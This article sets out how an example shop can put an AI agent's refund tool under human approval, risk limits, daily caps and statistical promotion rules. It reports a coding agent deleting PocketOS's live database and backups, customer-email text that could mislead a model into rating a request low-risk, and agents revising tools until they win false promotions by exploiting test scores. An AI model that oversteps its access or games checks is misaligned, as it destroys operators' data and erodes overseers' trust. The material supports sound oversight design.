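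The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An operator should therefore check which date is in force. A function that refunds late parcels is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the article is still a useful standard for it. A clerk with five seconds per refund and no power to refuse would not meet that standard.

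### Fewer decisions and fresher reviewers

Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts. This suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. It doesn't prove that they catch more danger that way, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different approach, and most single commands are harmless.

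For the shop, a large decision would be whether to let the function handle foreign carriers at all. A manager can make that decision once, using the test results. By contrast, a manager who approves 50 payments with one click is still making 50 decisions, with less time for each.

In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules were meant to reduce prompts, and participants saw 10.9 on average instead of 18. But they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and about 60% of the actions beyond the user's request went through, the worst result of the three designs. Participants had personally approved 133 of these 148 actions. The shop's managers should therefore use "never" for actions they already know they would refuse, such as those involving accounts under investigation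 for fraud, rather than leave each decision to a clerk.

Repeated approvals shouldn't automatically become a standing permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules covered any Python script. Agents often save their tools as Python scripts, so such a rule approves in advance every tool the agent writes in Python. Auto mode ignores rules this broad. Hermes can suggest rules based on commands the user has often approved, but it never suggests one for recursive deletion.

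Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The shop could give its clerks two refusal buttons, one for a plan that is wrong for this order and one for a kind of request that the function shouldn't handle. The first leads to a repair and the second to a narrower contract.

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, having a second person check long unbroken runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. They did not test any of these. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new reviewer may not know that one carrier writes the month first in dates. If four clerks shared the shop's 200 daily requests, each would see 50, and it would be sensible to review them in two or three sittings with other work in between.

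An automated reviewer can decide some requests itself and pass the doubtful ones to a person. By default, when commands match Hermes's list of dangerous patterns, a second model approves those it considers low-risk, refuses the clearly dangerous ones and asks the user about the rest. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent normally has to look for a safer alternative, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

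During approved use, the shop needs a person to approve or reject every call, because those decisions are the evidence for the next stage. An automated reviewer can still help by marking unusual plans, such as a refund larger than the price of the order. But clerks may start to treat an unmarked plan as already checked.

### Planted errors

The shop can find out whether its clerks are really checking by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its study. Someone other than the clerks and the agent writes fake plans with realistic errors, such as a swapped date, a second refund for the same delay or a wrong amount. The software mixes these in with the real plans but refuses to carry them out, so a mistaken approval does no harm. The clerks know the shop does this but not when, and they learn right after each fake plan whether they caught it.

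In the invented example, clerks review 1,000 real calls over five days and correct 4, a correction rate of 0.4%. They also catch 13 of 20 planted errors, or 65%. With so few planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%. The clerks have probably missed some real errors too, so the shop can't take 0.4% as the function's error rate when deciding whether to promote it.

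The catch rate depends on how the shop plants its errors. If the planted errors are more obvious than the function's real mistakes, clerks will seem more careful than they are. Planting 20 errors also raises the error rate to several times what the clerks' own corrections suggest, which may keep clerks alert. This helps while the planting continues, but the 65% catch rate is weak evidence of how well they would check after it stopped.

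The shop should review each of the seven missed errors. If most were second refunds for the same delay, the approval screen probably doesn't show earlier refunds clearly enough, and the shop should change the screen before blaming the clerks. If one clerk missed most of them late in the afternoon, shorter review sessions would be a better remedy.

Planted errors test only for faults somebody has thought of. To look for other faults, the shop can hide the function's plan for a small random share of requests until the clerk has decided what to pay, as it did in the shadow run. If clerks disagree with the function noticeably more often on these requests than on the rest, they have been following its plans instead of checking them.

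## Limiting the first automatic calls to low-risk actions

During probation, the example shop's refund function pays refunds of 20 euros or less without a clerk's approval. To set this limit, the shop has to decide which calls are low-risk and block all others unless a clerk approves them.

### Classifying each call

Some schemes give each tool a single risk grade. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), language models grade tools from 1 to 5 after reading only their names and descriptions. This is quick, but the refund function would get the same grade whether it pays out 12 euros or 400.

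*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) grades the risk of each call, meaning the tool together with its inputs, rather than the tool alone. The lowest of its four tiers covers calls that only read. The second covers small reversible changes, such as drafting an email without sending it. The third covers calls that outsiders will see or that affect money or privacy, and the highest covers calls that are destructive or hard to reverse. Calls to the same tool can fall into different tiers. For example, a tool that deletes emails in bulk might remove a few old newsletters if given a narrow filter, but empty the whole mailbox if given none.

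Younesi set the boundaries between tiers before running any tests and did not adjust them to improve the results. The shop should do the same, because a manager who already knows how many clerk hours each boundary would save may be tempted to call more refunds low-risk.

The software should assess the risk of a refund call from the plan that the function returns, because the function's only input is an order number, and the amount and recipient appear only in the plan. It can classify the plan by what the call would change, whether and how fast somebody could undo it, how much it could affect, and who would be harmed if it is wrong.

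| Call | What changes | Way back | Most it could affect | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one order | Nothing | None if the data reaches the wrong person | One customer's details | The customer |
| Refund 12 euros to the original card | Money leaves the shop | The customer would have to return it | 12 euros | The shop |
| Refund 400 euros to an account opened yesterday | Money leaves the shop | Unlikely in a case of fraud | 400 euros | The shop |
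| Refuse a 12-euro refund that is due | Nothing | A clerk can pay later, if the customer complains | 12 euros | The customer |

The last row is easy to overlook because refusing a refund moves no money. A shop that worries only about its own losses would let the function refuse refunds freely, and customers who don't complain about a wrong refusal would lose their money. During probation, a clerk should therefore review any request that the function would refuse.

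Reversibility needs more than a yes or no. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, sort actions into five grades. Some actions have an exact inverse, and some can be reversed only while a condition holds. Others can be made good at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The last two grades are for actions that use something up for good and actions with effects outside the system. Each step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1, with 0 for the last two grades, and a sequence π scores as low as its weakest step:

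φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in π.

The software blocks any call that scores below 0.80, which would include every refund the shop pays. Staff can delete the note on the order, but they can't unsend the email, so the whole sequence scores 0 whether the refund is 5 euros or 5,000.

Kang and colleagues tried the gate on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three fields. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. In retail, gpt-oss-120B had the best score without the gate, but adding the gate lowered it from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks and don't count the harm that the gate prevented, so they understate its value. Still, a shop that refused every irreversible action could not automate refunds, so it is more sensible to accept an irreversible loss if it is small and the shop bears it.

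### GitLab, AWS and Singapore

Three published schemes differ on which calls can run automatically and which need approval. The simplest is in GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a test feature of its software development platform. It sorts tools into those that read, write or delete. An owner can set each tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny", and an agent can't see a denied tool. By default, reading is allowed, while writing and deleting require approval. A project owner can tighten the wider group's rules for that project but not loosen them. If a persistent error keeps the software from working out the rules, the agent gets no tools.

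The documentation is unclear about tools that nobody has configured. According to one passage, they follow the defaults for their category, but according to another, they are always allowed. This matters for tools that agents write, because very likely nobody has configured a tool written last night. The shop's software should require approval for any tool without a rule.

GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a proposal for a user's own settings, comes closer to classifying calls. A user could allow commands that begin with "npm", a program for managing JavaScript code, but still be asked before "npm publish", which releases code to the public. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. The proposal's example also asks before "npm run deploy", but if the software matches that text exactly, the same command with one more word would match only the broad permission and run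 without the user being asked.

Under *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, reads run without review, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The classification should also take account of circumstances such as the time of day, how often the agent makes such requests, and recent anomalies. Fixed rules should determine the final risk class, because text in the request could mislead a language model into marking it as low-risk. For the refund function, that text would be a customer's email.

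AWS also covers standing permissions, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of calls once and later calls that match it go ahead. Probation is one such permission. AWS recommends limiting each permission to a specific command, resource or form of input, and not granting permissions that cover every use of an operation. For riskier operations, it recommends either excluding them from standing permissions or having someone reconfirm the permissions at set intervals.

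Singapore's government launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists factors to weigh instead of setting fixed categories. The factors include how well the field tolerates errors, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can write as well as read, and how easy its actions are to reverse. An action that creates an obligation, such as a sale, may be hard to reverse.

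In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes and changes to permissions.

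Dayos reasons that errors in the first group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That seems too optimistic for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access granted to the wrong person, but that person may already have read the files. The line between an access request and a permission change is also unclear, although Dayos puts access requests in the least restricted tier and permission changes in the most restricted.

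| Scheme | What it classifies | What runs alone by default | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Tools | Reads | Whether a read is sensitive, and whether a write is small |
| AWS | Operations and their circumstances | Reads | Where low-risk writes end, and how strict "stricter" approval is |
| Singapore | Uses and actions | Nothing specified | The weight of each factor, and any limits on amounts |

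All three schemes put approval outside the agent's control and treat changes more strictly than reads. By default, they would also have a person approve every refund: GitLab's because a refund is a write, AWS's because it is a payment, and Singapore's because it lists payments as irreversible.

Yet both AWS and Singapore describe exceptions based on amount. Singapore's IMDA describes requiring approval only for an agent's payments above a set amount, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a 500-dollar refund limit as an example. Neither explains how to choose the amount. The shop can justify 20 euros by its record from approved use and by a limit on the total it could lose, but choosing the amount is still a business decision about how much to risk.

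### Enforcing the limits

A 20-euro limit in the agent's instructions would be no more binding than an instruction to ask for approval, because a customer could persuade the agent by email that an exception applies. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* says instructions are insufficient for this reason and recommends a check outside the agent that runs before every call, whatever led the agent to make it. A limit in the tool's own code is also weak if the agent can edit that code. In the shop, the limit belongs in the part that staff wrote to apply the plans.

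In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent used an access token with full rights and deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. A token valid only for the test environment could not have deleted the live data.

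The refund function's payments should therefore go through an account that can only refund an existing order to its original card. Many payment providers may not offer an account with a 20-euro limit. If the provider doesn't, the part that applies refunds has to enforce the limit, and that part should get a more careful review than the function itself.

The shop can also hide the function from the agent when the agent has no reason to use it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes hiding tools that send, delete, share or pay until the required authorisation is on record. This should reduce careless calls, but the payment account must still reject any that get through.

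The next step is to check the inputs. AWS's refund rule runs at a gateway between the agent and its tools and reads the amount from the call. In the shop, such a rule has to run between the plan and the payment, where the amount is known.

Enforced limits apply exactly as written, including any mistakes. AWS's example says it allows refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but comparing a limit in euros with an amount in cents would not be. The shop should test plans for 19.99, 20.00 and 20.01 euros, a negative amount and a foreign currency. AWS's gateway can also run new rules in a mode that only records what they would have allowed or blocked, which is a good way to try them on live requests before enforcing them.

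A limit also works only where the software applies it. As of August 2026, GitLab did not apply its tool rules to agent sessions on users' own computers unless someone turned on a setting that was off by default. The shop should list every route to its payment system and try a forbidden refund through each one.

The shop can also reduce risk by starting with only some of the eligible calls. It might let the function handle a random tenth of the small refunds for a few days, or all of those from one country's site. The random sample would better represent small refunds as a whole. Mistakes are easier to spot and correct on a single site, but the results may not hold elsewhere, especially if the shop uses different carriers in each country.

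Finally, the permission should have an expiry date. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends registering each tool with a fixed version and a deadline for its next review. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data company Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent a credential that covers one monthly cycle and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. If nobody renews the refund function's permission after, say, 30 days, its calls should need approval again, so that a forgotten trial doesn't turn into automatic use without anybody deciding that it should.

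### The 800-euro cap

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds. An agent stuck in a loop could pay thousands of them at 20 euros each, so the shop also caps the function's automatic payments at 800 euros a day. If the function makes n automatic payments in a day, the most it can lose is

L ≤ min(20n, 800) euros.

The limit per refund alone would allow a loss of 1,200 euros with 60 payments and 100,000 euros with 5,000. The cap keeps the loss to 800 euros or less in both cases, even if every payment is wrong, so the shop doesn't need to know the function's error rate to know the most it could lose in a day. This is very useful at the start of probation, when the clerks' correction rate is the main evidence and the clerks have been missing about a third of the planted errors.

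The cap will sometimes stop correct payments too. If all 60 small refunds are due, the function reaches the cap whenever they average more than about 13.30 euros, and the remaining requests go to clerks. This takes some extra time, but every customer still gets an answer.

The rules at AWS's gateway can't enforce such a cap by themselves. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, they see the inputs of the present call and the identity of the caller, but no record of earlier calls. The shop needs a separate counter, and two details of the counter matter:

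- The software must reserve the amount before it pays, in a single database operation. If 780 euros have gone out and two 20-euro refunds arrive together, both might otherwise find room and take the total to 820.
- The cap should cover any period of 24 hours. If it resets at midnight, a loop that starts at 23:50 can pay out 1,600 euros in 20 minutes.

A rate limit gives people time to react before the money is gone. AWS warns against treating such limits only as a way to reduce computing costs, because a runaway loop can do damage before anybody responds. For a shop that expects 60 automatic refunds a day, a limit of 20 an hour would be enough. With that limit, a loop paying out 20 euros each time would take about two hours to reach the cap instead of a few seconds.

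The cap limits only how much money the function pays out in a day, so a fault that nobody notices for a week can cost up to 5,600 euros. The cap also doesn't limit the number of mistaken emails, so the applying part needs a separate limit on those.

### When low-risk calls do harm

Read-only calls are the clearest example of calls that look safer than they are. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) puts 920 of 968 tools in its lowest tier because they only look things up, and that tier includes access to financial data. But nobody can take back a bank statement that an agent has shown to the wrong customer. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* handles this better by putting reads of sensitive data in the middle of its five levels. The shop's lookup tool should return one order at a time, only for the customer in the conversation, and with only the fields needed for the refund.

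Small errors also add up without reaching the cap. If 5% of the 60 daily refunds are wrong, the shop loses up to 60 euros a day, or nearly 22,000 a year. Some of those refunds may go to dishonest customers, who will make more claims once they learn that the shop pays those under 20 euros without a person looking at them. A yearly budget for wrong refunds, or a limit per customer, would control these losses better than a lower daily cap.

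Calls that are safe one by one can be harmful together. Suppose another tool lets the agent correct a customer's email address. The change costs nothing and is easy to reverse. But a thief who gets the agent to switch the address to one they control could use it to take over the account and spend any later refunds issued as credit. A check on each call would pass every step. The weakest-step rule of Kang and colleagues doesn't help either, because it never rates a sequence as worse than its worst step. The shop can block known combinations, for instance by sending any refund to a clerk if the account details changed in the past 30 days, but it can't list every harmful combination.

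### Widening the scope in steps

The main objection to probation is that success on easy calls is weak evidence of success on hard ones. Small refunds probably come mostly from simple domestic orders, while large ones are more likely to involve several parcels, foreign carriers or fraud. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' abilities as jagged, very good in some areas and much weaker in others. Stored code is more predictable than a model, but its reliability can also be uneven. If a separate part of the function handles orders with several parcels, thousands of small refunds might never run that part.

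The objection is right about a jump from 20-euro refunds straight to automatic use. The shop can instead widen the scope gradually and use other evidence along the way. Clerks still approve 140 larger refunds a day, and their corrections give direct evidence about the harder calls, even though the clerks miss some errors. Programmers can also check which lines of code the automatic calls have run. Any line that has never run needs its own tests before the scope widens to include it.

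Each step should change only one boundary. The shop might raise the limit per refund from 20 to 40 euros and leave the daily cap at 800. The most the function can pay out in a day stays the same, although fewer refunds may fit under the cap. For the first week, the function could pay a random half of the refunds in the new range while clerks decide the other half without seeing its plans. If the function pays more on average than the clerks do, the shop can return to 20 euros before the difference becomes expensive. The shop should add a foreign carrier in a separate step, because if it made both changes at once and errors rose, nobody would know which change caused them.

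GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, expanded its use of coding agents in stages, according to IMDA. In the first phase, which began in October 2025, only GovTech staff could use the agents, and only on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a way to connect to approved tools. It also fixed practical problems that the phase revealed, such as too many approval requests. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

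Increasing refund amounts in steps limits what the shop can lose while it finds out whether the tool handles larger refunds correctly. The first 40-euro refund is still as untested in automatic use as the first 20-euro one was. Some differences can't be divided into steps. A shop can approach 400 euros gradually, but an account is either under investigation for fraud or it isn't. Cases like that may also be too rare to build up a useful record, so clerks can keep handling them permanently.

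Only a manager should be able to loosen the agent's limits, but any clerk should be able to tighten them at once, and GitLab's rule for projects is a sensible model for this. The agent should not be able to change its own limits. The number of good calls the shop needs each time before the manager loosens the limits depends on the error rate it is willing to accept.

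## Deciding when a tool has earned promotion

The shop's refund function needs a good record to move from approved use to probation, and a better one to move from probation to automatic use. A short run of successes isn't enough for either move, because a function that gets nearly one refund in ten wrong can still make 30 correct payments in a row.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every call fails with the same probability p, and that calls are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n calls all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left, u, is called the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

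(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect under study. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. For the refund function, 30 clean calls give a bound of 9.5%, and 300 give 1.0%.

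An operator can also start with the failure rate it is willing to accept, ε, and work out how many clean calls would rule out anything worse:

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this formula to decide when an agent may perform a class of action unattended. The formula requires 29 clean runs for a tolerated failure rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. The paper contrasts these numbers with the common rule of ten clean approvals, which leaves an upper bound of 25.9% on the failure rate. Ten runs aren't enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Someone who started with no idea of the failure rate would put the chance of the eleventh action failing at about 8%, not 26%.

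The tolerated error rate is a business decision. If the shop accepts a 1% error rate on 60 small refunds a day, its expected loss is at most 12 euros a day. It needs 299 calls without an error to rule out a higher rate.

### When some calls have failed

One failure doesn't have to end a tool's chances. If x of n calls fail, the bound u is the rate at which x or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

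Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x.

For large n, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two, 7.8 after three and 9.2 after four.

| Failures | Bound after 30 calls | Bound after 300 calls | Bound after 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
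| 4 | 28.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The operator may also know something about the tool before its first call. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a distribution over possible failure rates that each new call updates. A Beta(a, b) prior is convenient because it has the same effect as starting the tool's record with a failures and b successes. After f failures in n calls, the mean of the updated distribution is (a + f) / (a + b + n).

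Beta(1, 1) treats every failure rate as equally likely. With that prior, 30 clean calls leave a 5% chance that the rate is above 9.2%, which is close to the result from the rule of three. If an operator's earlier tools failed about 1% of the time, it might start from Beta(1, 99) instead. The corresponding limit is then 3.0% before the new tool has run, and 30 clean calls lower it only to 2.3%. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the other tools. This is reasonable if they did similar work, but a clean record from tools that look up addresses says little about whether to trust one that pays out money. An operator who uses such a prior should also report the result with Beta(1, 1), so that whoever approves the promotion can see how much the prior contributed.

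### Published promotion rules

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, describe an agent that turns its past experience into skills. A new skill is on probation until its reliability score passes a threshold after enough uses. The score is

η = (passes + 1) / (trials + 2),

which is the average success rate under a Beta(1, 1) prior. Eight clean runs give a score of 0.9, although they don't exclude a failure rate of 31%. A skill with 89 successes in 98 runs also scores 0.9, and its bound is about 15.5%. The score is a sensible way to rank skills, but it hides how much evidence lies behind it, so the required number of uses matters more than the threshold. The stakes are also lower than in the shop, because the agent can go back to its stored experience when a skill fails.

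*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule to decide when an agent may handle more sensitive information. The agent is promoted if its average score over the last 100 operations exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. If all operations count equally, 99 successes and one violation are just enough, and the bound is 4.7%. But operations on sensitive data count for more, and the operator chooses by how much. If each one counted five times, ten clean operations on sensitive data would score 51/52, or 0.981, and the agent would pass with a bound of 25.9%.

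Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a fuller rule. An agent begins by observing a professional, then produces drafts in a sandbox, then makes proposals that a person must approve, and finally works alone under monitoring. Each skill moves through these tiers separately. Let ρ(W) be the correction rate in a window W of consecutive outputs. After the observation tier, a skill moves up only if it meets four conditions:

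- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
- Its correction rate is no higher than a set limit.
- Enough of its outputs reach a set quality score, if a validated scorer is available.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Read strictly, the first condition requires the correction rate to fall, so a tool that needed no corrections in either window fails it. A tool with a steady error rate passes or fails by chance. If its true rate is 0.4% and each window holds 250 calls, its correction rate will be lower in the later window about 35% of the time.

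The condition makes more sense for the agents Weber and Taneja have in mind, which learn from each correction. A stored function doesn't learn between versions, so if clerks correct the same version less often this week than last, the requests may have become easier or the clerks may have stopped checking. Neither is a reason to promote it. For stored tools, the shop should drop this condition and keep the other three.

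Weber and Taneja recognise that reviewers may be inattentive and recommend planting errors to test them. Their pilot compared ways of producing advice, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge. The average quality score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the system had organised the professional's methods. The pilot didn't test the promotion rule, and no skill moved up or down a tier.

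Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested a promotion rule in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, but only in simulation. The rule raises an agent's authority by one level after three consecutive readings above a set margin. They chose three as a design value rather than deriving it from data, and the levels in the simulation carried no actual permissions. The results show how quickly authority would rise after a disturbance, but not whether the agent would deserve it.

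### Errors that reviewers miss

All these calculations assume that somebody notices every failure. In the invented example, clerks corrected 4 of 1,000 payments during approved use but caught only 13 of 20 planted errors. If the clerks are equally good at catching real errors, the function made about 4 ÷ 0.65, or 6, errors in the 1,000 calls. Both counts are small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 2 to 17.

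About two of those six errors would have reached customers during approved use, but all six would during probation, because no clerk would be there to stop them.

A perfectly clean record needs the same adjustment. If reviewers catch a share c of errors, the bound after n calls without a correction is about

u ≈ 3 / (c × n).

If these clerks catch 65% of errors, 300 calls without a correction give an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate, instead of 1%. If they catch 41%, the low end of their plausible range, the bound is 2.4%.

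Taneja and Weber point out a related flaw in their own method. Their record counts only actions that a person has approved, so it measures how often the agent fails with a reviewer in place, while the operator needs to know how often it would fail without one. They see no way to work out that second rate from approvals alone. The shop is somewhat better off because it also records what the function proposed before each correction, and the planted errors give it an estimate of what the clerks missed.

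Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that they found none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulatory guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Customer complaints are an equally poor measure of how often the shop's refunds are wrong, since few people complain about a refund they weren't owed.

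Even so, the shop can reasonably begin probation with this record. If small refunds go wrong as often as others, an error rate of 6 in 1,000 means one wrong payment about every three days, and 17 in 1,000 means about one a day. Each would cost at most 20 euros. This record would not justify automatic use, where one wrong payment could cost several hundred euros.

### Choosing among many tools

An operator with many agents may have hundreds of tools waiting for promotion. Suppose it has 200, and each fails on 5% of calls. Each tool has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of getting through 30 calls without a failure. About 43 of the 200 will therefore have the same record as a tool that never fails.

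The simplest remedy is to test the survivors again on new calls. If each of the 43 tools needs another 59 clean calls, only about two will pass. Alternatively, the operator can require more clean calls from the start. To keep the chance of promoting even one of the 200 below 5%, the operator would have to require 162 clean calls from each, compared with 59 for a single tool. Taneja and Weber estimate that an operator who promotes 100 tools separately at the 95% level should expect about five mistakes. That is a worst case, because it assumes that every tool fails just as often as the operator will tolerate.

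When an operator compares several versions of a tool and keeps the best, the highest score tends to be partly luck. *Cortex* (2026) tested its promotion process on 29 candidates for which the right decision was known in advance, including placebos that should have had no effect. Ten candidates, seven of them placebos, appeared to improve the agent's results although the agent had never opened them. For nine of the ten, the whole gain came from a single run of a single task. The process rejected all ten because it also required evidence that the agent had used the candidate.

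When two versions handle the same requests, the requests that only one of them gets right help show which is better. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) count these as wins and losses for the new version. If the versions were equally good, eight wins and no losses would happen by chance once in 256 comparisons, so that result is convincing. A result at least as good as five wins and three losses would happen 36% of the time. Their test can also give losses more weight. If the shop considers breaking a refund that used to work three times as bad as fixing one that didn't, the new version needs eleven wins without a loss.

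An agent that keeps revising a tool against the same test cases can also exploit what earlier scores revealed about those cases. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often this leads to false promotions. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a data classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers used different rules to choose which to keep. They checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that had not been used by any of the rules.

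Promoting the best change whenever its score rose produced 75 false promotions in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all promotions. A test set five times as large only reduced the number to 71. The researchers' own rule produced none. Under that rule, the model receives only whether a change was accepted, not its score, and promotion requires stronger evidence in later rounds.

The final classifiers were about equally good under both rules, improving by 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points. False promotions did little lasting harm there because later changes made up for them. They would matter more for a payment tool, since later changes can't make up for wrong payments.

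### Checking the record every day

The rule of three applies when the operator fixes the number of calls in advance and looks at the result once. An operator who checks the record every evening and promotes the tool as soon as it looks good enough gives it many chances to pass by luck.

Under Taneja and Weber's rule, the count of approvals returns to zero whenever a person rejects an action, and then the agent starts again. Requiring 59 clean approvals in a row should keep out 95% of agents that fail 5% of the time, but with unlimited attempts every such agent eventually passes. Taneja and Weber calculate that this takes 392 approvals on average, but they treat that as the work the rule requires, not as a weakness. At 200 requests a day, a refund function that got one payment in twenty wrong would pass in about two days.

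Sequential tests solve this problem because they remain valid however often the operator checks the results. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains one such test as a betting game. The tester starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the new version of an agent is better than the old one. If it isn't, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore stop and accept the new version as soon as the tester's total reaches 20 units.

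In ZayxShawn's experiments, small language models revised their own instructions, and one of the available revisions was a real improvement. Under the usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes were not improvements. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement, and did so in every run. It limits the risk of a false acceptance for each candidate separately, so an operator who tests hundreds of candidates still has to account for how many are tested.

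The shop can adapt the game to an absolute standard by betting that the function's failure rate is 0.2% rather than 1%. Its stake after s successes and f failures is

W = (0.998 / 0.990)ˢ × (0.002 / 0.010)ᶠ.

Each success raises the stake by about 0.8%, and each failure cuts it to a fifth. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the manager checks it after every call. A function with no failures needs 373 calls to reach 20, compared with 299 for a single check at the end. Each failure adds about 200 calls. After the 1,000 calls of approved use, with four corrections, the stake is only 4.8. The function would have passed under the fixed calculation, which gives a bound of 0.9% for the same record.

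Repairs raise the same issue over a longer period, because if the agent fixes and resubmits the function after every failed trial, one version will eventually pass by luck. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each change a smaller share of one overall error budget, though this may mean that the system never accepts another change. The shop could divide its budget as Sun and colleagues do for successive rounds, with 1/2 going to the first version, 1/6 to the second and 1/12 to the third. With a total budget of 5% and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, the first version would need 368 clean calls, the second 477 and the third 546. The shop would have to test each version on new calls.

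### Calls that resemble one another

Refund requests aren't independent. If the function misreads one date from a carrier, it will misread nearly all of that carrier's dates, and if it handles one request involving another carrier correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too. Three hundred clean calls may therefore provide much less evidence than 300 independent calls would.

In the extreme case, the outcome depends only on the carrier. If the 300 calls came from six carriers, the shop would really have six observations, and the bound would be 39% instead of 1%. A milder case is more realistic. If calls come in similar groups of m, and the correlation between calls in the same group is r, the record is worth about

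n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent calls. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 300 calls count as 107, and the bound is 2.8%. The shop won't know r exactly, but it can estimate it from past errors or see how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

When their agent first derives a procedure from experience, Tang and colleagues require evidence from a minimum number of separate episodes, so one long session can't count as several confirmations. The shop could similarly require clean calls from every carrier, on weekdays and weekends, and through every branch of the code.

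Each important group of calls should also have its own upper bound on the failure rate. If only 12 of 300 clean calls involved foreign carriers, the bound for foreign carriers is 22%, compared with 1% overall. A manager who sees both figures may decide to promote the function for domestic orders only.

### How long probation takes

On probation, the function pays about 60 small refunds a day without approval. An auditor later checks one in five against the carrier's records, which gives 12 audited calls a day and 300 in 25 days. The software has to choose the calls at random after payment so that neither the agent nor the auditor can influence the selection. If all 300 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. These audits are better evidence than approved use because nobody filtered the function's payments first. The auditor can miss errors too, so the shop should also plant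 a few errors in the audits.

Requiring a perfect record would reject many good tools. A function that fails once in 250 calls is well within the 1% limit, yet it has only a 30% chance of passing 300 audits in a row. The shop can make the trial fairer by auditing more calls and allowing a failure or two. Under each plan in the table, a function with a 1% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

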